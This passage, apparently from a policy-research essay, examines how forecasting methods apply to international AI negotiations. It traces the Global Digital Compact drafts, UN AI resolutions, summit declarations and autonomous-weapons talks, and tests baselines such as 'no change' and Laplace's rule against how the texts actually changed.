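The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not given instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. If so, the hours delegates spent rewording what would be negotiated could not have secured Russia's agreement. Delegates suspected a "two-level game", in which a negotiator uses limits set at home, real or exaggerated, to extract concessions abroad. An outsider could not tell from transcripts whether the limits were real, and it isn't obvious that the other delegations could.

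Blanchard and Goussac's interviews suggest that the same problem affects many governments. Humanitarian concerns tend to weigh more when the foreign ministry leads on the subject, and military usefulness tends to weigh more when the defence ministry leads. Governments rarely state these calculations in the debate, so it looks like a simple choice for or against a treaty. A researcher coding only the speeches would find two camps and miss the governments that might change their position.

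The decisive bargaining took place off the record. Russian and American delegates gathered around the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, as the Friday deadline approached, and the later drafts appeared on a screen in a closed meeting. The American delegation said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but no conference document records what they said to each other. Several countries that are not CCW members were excluded from the talks, which led to a protest on the last day, when Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair.

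A forecaster most needed to know the weakest text the majority would accept, but could not have known it the weekend before. Everyone knew that Russia might refuse a strong text, but it was far less clear whether the treaty's supporters would refuse a weak one. On Tuesday Pakistan said that the decision would make or break the convention's credibility, which sounded like a warning against accepting a weak text. By Friday Brazil, one of the seven sponsors, was arguing the opposite. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," hours before the majority gave up the word "negotiate".

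## Can the methods be used on negotiations about civilian and frontier AI?

Governments have also negotiated about AI outside the military field, both on everyday uses and on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The records they left vary widely, and so do the methods a forecaster can use:

| Process | Public record | What adoption takes | Most feasible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Submissions, successive drafts, one procedural vote | Consensus if possible, otherwise a General Assembly vote | Tracing clauses, coding blocs |
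| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Submissions, a summary of views, successive drafts | The same | The same |
| AI summit declarations | Final texts and lists of signatories | Signature by the willing | Predicting each signature |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Some drafts and the final treaty | Agreement on a text, then signature and ratification | Tracing clauses, predicting membership |
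| United States and China | Brief official statements | Agreement of both governments | Probabilities from experts or AI forecasters |

At AI summits the host steers the drafting and other governments decide whether to sign, so the main thing to forecast is who will sign. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the first declaration, at Bletchley Park in 2023. In Paris in February 2025, China signed but the United States and Britain refused. A forecaster who expected governments to repeat their earlier choice would have been wrong about the United States and Britain.

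The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, creates a different problem because no single point on an issue scale describes its outcome on private companies. Negotiators disagreed about whether the convention should cover these companies, and the final text lets each party choose how to deal with them.

The methods are hard to use on talks between the United States and China because there are few public documents. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the public saw no drafts. The outcome of talks between two parties depends on what each would accept, and neither has much reason to reveal it.

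The Global Digital Compact has a much fuller record, so it is the best case for testing the methods.

### What could the submissions predict?

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed it in 2021, and his technology envoy collected written submissions until April 2023. Komaitis's *The Global Digital Compact* (2024) reviewed all 178 submissions, one of which was a duplicate. DNSRF's *What to look out for in the Zero-Draft* (2024) analysed the other 177 with software. The body that manages Australia's internet domain paid for both studies.

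Going by DNSRF's percentages, governments and intergovernmental organisations together sent only 37 submissions. Civil society and academia sent 79, companies 15, the internet's technical community 13, and other bodies 33. No African government sent its own submission, though some belonged to groups that sent one, such as the Group of 77 and China (G77), the main bloc of developing countries. Only 25 submissions covered every issue. A dataset of national positions built from this material would therefore consist mostly of gaps and group statements.

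The software ranked human rights as the top theme, followed by internet access, an open internet, data governance and AI. A forecaster can use this ranking to see what people wanted to discuss, but not what they would accept.

The one clear message Komaitis found was that the submissions did not support new processes. Twenty-six of them mentioned the Internet Governance Forum, an existing UN discussion forum, and the need to avoid duplicating or displacing it. Guterres had suggested a new Digital Cooperation Forum, but the first draft left it out. *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024), published by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, interprets the omission as a sign that negotiators had listened.

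But the Compact created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, and led to a new UN office for digital technology. A forecast of "no new bodies" would have been right about the forum and wrong about these three. One likely reason is that the objections concerned the internet, which already had a UN forum, while AI did not. The submissions also closed almost a year before the first draft, so submitters could not respond to its specific proposals.

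Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders (2024)* (2024) gives AI-generated summaries of what each government said at a consultation in February 2024. Brazil supported an international scientific body or forum on digital technology, including AI, and China called the UN the most suitable place to discuss AI rules, both of which pointed towards the outcome.

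The summaries need checking, however. In one, Cabo Verde agrees with Uganda, "representing the G7 nations", when Uganda was speaking for the G77. Software that used this summary to find coalitions would wrongly group Cabo Verde with the G7. In another, one of the chairs, Chola Milambo, appears as two ambassadors called Chula and Milambo.

### Following a panel, a dialogue and a fund

The UN ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations and wrote the drafts. Three of their AI proposals changed as follows:

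| Text | Scientific panel | Dialogue | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April 2024 | On AI, reporting every six months | Annual, with experts from government, companies and civil society | Global fund, with a target of $100 million |
| Revision 1, 15 May | On AI and emerging technologies, no set interval for reports | Annual "contact group" of government experts | Fund, still $100 million |
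| Revision 2, 26 June | On AI, reporting annually | Annual, among member states | Fund, no amount |
| Revision 3, 11 July | On AI, no mention of reports | Governments and all stakeholders, no longer annual | "Innovative financing options" |
| Adopted text, 22 September | As in July, with "Independent" in its name | As in July, without the link to the panel's work | "Innovative voluntary financing options" |

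The first three versions come from the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) and its May and June revisions. The fourth is the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024). ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces the adopted paragraphs.

These drafts can be used to test the "no change" baseline, which predicts that the latest text will stand. One way to do this is to compare each draft with the adopted text on seven yes-or-no questions: whether there is a panel, whether it covers only AI, whether the text sets an interval for the panel's reports, whether the Dialogue is annual, whether people from outside government take part in it, whether there is a fund, and whether the text names an amount. The zero draft matches the adopted text on three questions, Revision 1 on two, Revision 2 on three and Revision 3 on all seven.

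Someone who predicted "no change" would therefore have done badly until late June and perfectly from mid-July. Four of the seven answers changed in the 15 days between the second and third revisions. A different list of questions would give different scores. Some of the questions are also linked, since a text that doesn't create a fund is unlikely to name an amount for one.

Following the trend would not have worked reliably either. The commitments on money became steadily vaguer, so a forecaster who expected further weakening would have been right about the fund. The same approach would have failed on the Dialogue, because negotiators removed companies and civil society as full participants in May but brought them back in July.

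In the final change to the money clause, negotiators added the word "voluntary", which protects potential donors. They also changed an invitation to the Secretary-General into a request, and told him to take account of an advisory body's recommendation for a global fund. Supporters of the fund could therefore return to the idea later, but an incorporation rate that counted only whether the fund survived would give them a score of zero.

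### Which state asked for the changes?

The third revision went to governments under a silence procedure. The text would stand unless a state objected by 3 p.m. New York time on 16 July, in which case only the disputed passages would reopen. *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (Friedrich Naumann Foundation, 2024) reports that more than ten states objected. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024) names the EU, the G77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia among the objectors, and lists the main AI paragraphs among those reopened.

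That is still not enough to attribute the wording to anyone. The day after the deadline, Veni Markovski of ICANN told a mailing list that he knew some of the disputed paragraphs but not the objections to them. The drafters never officially published the third revision. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) reports that an unofficial copy of the fourth appeared only on 28 August, so for weeks outsiders could not see where states disagreed.

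Surasky's list also predicted the changes poorly. The paragraphs on the panel and the Dialogue hardly changed, although he listed both. The paragraph on money changed more, and he hadn't listed it. He included only the objections that seemed most substantial, so the money paragraph may have been reopened too. His blog is a useful lead but needs checking. For example, it links an American-led AI resolution to China's position and a Chinese-led one to the American position.

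Attributing the changes to blocs is more plausible. *Global Digital Compact* (2025), by the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, reports that developed countries resisted new UN bodies and wanted companies and civil society involved in governance. Developing countries wanted governments and the UN at the centre, and they pressed for financing. The weaker panel, the disappearance of the fund and the return of outside participants to the Dialogue all fit the developed countries' preferences. But the G77 objected to the July text as well, perhaps because it was already too weak. Nothing in the public record identifies the government that removed the $100 million.

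Even a close match between a proposal and the text can mislead. In April 2024 the *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024), from the non-governmental Internet Society, proposed limiting the heading of the AI chapter to AI, because the chapter covered no other emerging technology. It also proposed deleting a commitment on cross-border data. The data commitment disappeared in May and the heading changed in July, so text-matching software would record two successes for the Internet Society.

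Yet in July the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024) still quoted the old heading and marked it as a concern. The organisation had apparently not noticed that the heading had been changed as it wanted, which makes it less likely that it had negotiated the change. It also asked for several paragraphs on follow-up to be deleted, including those on the proposed UN office and a high-level review, but they remained.

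The one recorded vote is weak evidence of states' positions on AI. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future, the broader agreement to which the Compact was attached. The amendment would have added that the UN must not intervene in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the whole package without a vote. China abstained on the motion but welcomed the Compact the next day, so it would have been a mistake to code its abstention as opposition to the Compact.

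The Compact passed by consensus, but the vote showed that the Assembly could decide by voting if a state tried to block it. Russia therefore had no veto, unlike in the talks on autonomous weapons, so the veto model would have given its objection far too much weight.

### Negotiating the panel and the Dialogue

The Compact left the design of the panel and the Dialogue to a second negotiation, led by Costa Rica and Spain in 2025. This gives forecasters a rare chance to test whether the record of the first negotiation helps predict the second.

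The second record has similar gaps. The United Nations' February paper, *Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025), combines the views of member states into one outline without naming the states. The later drafts do show how a clause developed. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the opening paragraph described the Compact as covering the "non-military domain". The third revision stated that the resolution itself did not cover military AI. The fourth also applied the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue.

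Each version closed a gap in the previous one. Edit distance would show only a few added words, but a reader can see that the limit first described an earlier agreement and later applied to the work of two future bodies. The drafts don't show who wanted this change. It might have been a military power trying to keep the UN away from its programmes, or a supporter of an autonomous-weapons treaty trying to avoid a competing forum.

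On 17 June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that the G77 and China had said they could not support the current draft. They wanted more help for developing countries and a leading role for governments. Ten weeks later, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) passed without a vote. A forecaster who had treated the statement as a veto would have wrongly predicted failure. The G77 and China had objected to one draft and left room for a better one, so their statement revealed a bargaining position more than a reservation point.

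The result was a 40-member panel, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), and an annual Dialogue. Negotiators had deleted the word "annual" in July 2024, but it returned a year later. In January 2026, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a roadmap for the "new Annual Global Dialogue". A forecaster who predicted in April 2024 that the UN would hold a yearly dialogue on AI would have been wrong about the Compact but right about what the UN eventually created.

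### What may not carry over from climate and arms control

Climate researchers can draw on three decades of conferences, while UN negotiations on civilian AI began only recently. Consider four texts: General Assembly resolutions on AI from March and July 2024, the Compact, and the 2025 resolution on the panel and Dialogue. The Assembly adopted all four. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one success and one failure to the record:

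$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{cases} + 2} = \frac{4 + 1}{4 + 2} \approx 0.83$$

That suggests an 83 percent chance for the next such text. But if the true chance were 47 percent, four successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20. The list also leaves out any drafts that sponsors abandoned, and none of the four texts is a treaty. A forecaster can learn almost nothing from them about whether states would accept binding limits on frontier AI.

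New subjects also lack agreed scales for coding positions. Climate targets are easy to order from weak to strict, but the Compact's Dialogue changed from a mixed forum to a group of officials and back, and neither version is simply stronger. Many developed countries prefer the mixed forum, while the G77 and China prefer a more state-driven approach. A coder needs one scale for how often the Dialogue meets and another for who takes part, and should expect further issues to appear during the talks. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) lists intellectual property and the "non-military domain" among the additions in June, three months before adoption.

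Companies are harder to include than states. They have no vote, but they build the AI systems, and UN texts increasingly address them directly. Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance counts ten appeals to technology companies in the UN Global Digital Compact (Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*). The proposed fund also depended on voluntary contributions from public, private and philanthropic sources. Companies' willingness to pay therefore mattered as much as some governments' positions, but state submissions don't record it. A bargaining model could treat large companies as participants with influence but no veto, though a forecaster would have to guess their influence scores.

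Counting states also understates the influence of whoever writes the first draft. Komaitis points out that the idea for the Compact came from the Secretary-General, not from member states. A summit host has a similar advantage. In both cases a forecaster should code the drafter's plans, because the drafter decides which proposals others have to argue against. The zero draft's panel and dialogue survived in some form even though developed countries disliked new bodies.

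Positions on AI can also seem to change within weeks. For example, a president might dismiss warnings about AI in September, accept some guardrails in early November, and tell foreign leaders two weeks later that the country opposes strict rules.

Averaging these remarks would produce a moderate position that the president may never have held. The remarks are also about different questions. Someone can accept a few guardrails at home and reject international regulation, so the remarks may show less change than they seem to. A forecaster should record the date and subject of each statement, and give more weight to what delegations do with an actual text.

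Even actions can be ambiguous. In April 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN commission's draft resolution that dealt partly with follow-up to the Compact, while 33 members supported it. Digital Watch's news round-up *TikTok nears US takeover deal as Washington secures control* reports that the UN's Economic and Social Council later adopted the resolution by consensus. The United States showed its dislike of the text in the commission but still let it pass in the larger body.

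### Familiar phrases and familiar blocs

The older methods still have some use despite these problems, because UN drafters reuse language about AI as they do about everything else. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appeared in the title of the March 2024 resolution and in every draft of the Compact, so a forecaster could have confidently predicted that it would be in the adopted text, as it is.

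States may not reuse language they have already agreed on. South Centre reports that within months of adopting the Compact, states were uncomfortable repeating its language in other UN resolutions. A phrase that states have accepted in several separate negotiations is therefore more likely to reappear than one from a single package deal.

The main blocs were also fairly stable. Komaitis, writing in Hendrix's collection, describes China and the G77 as a united front during the Compact talks, and the two took a common position again in June 2025. But Surasky reports disagreements within the G77, so a forecaster should start from the bloc's position and look for members that submit their own proposals.

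AI tools make these negotiations easier to follow. In March 2024, before the official zero draft came out, Diplo, the organisation behind Digital Watch, published three trial versions of the Compact. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) says that Diplo's AI system wrote two of them. Diplo did not present the trial versions as forecasts, but they can be tested as forecasts because they predate the official draft. Researchers could check whether they contained a panel, a dialogue and a fund, and compare the result with what diplomats expected at the time. This would be a better measure than general similarity, because any competent draft would mention human rights and the digital divide.

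A forecast of the next agreement needs equally specific questions. A July 2025 draft of the resolution on the panel and Dialogue assigned talks on a declaration to the diplomats leading the Compact's review, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). That review falls in the General Assembly's 2027–28 session. A forecaster could ask whether the Assembly will adopt a separate declaration on AI governance before the session ends in September 2028, then check the answer in the UN's document library.

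The 83 percent from Laplace's rule would be too high as a starting point for that question. It is the chance that the Assembly adopts a text once it receives one, but here states might never finish a text, or might put the same words into a broader document. The forecaster should estimate the probability of each of those outcomes separately. Questions about the content would probably be more informative: whether the declaration excludes military AI, whether it names a sum of money, and whether companies may speak in the Dialogue. The 2024 and 2025 drafts provide a baseline for all three.
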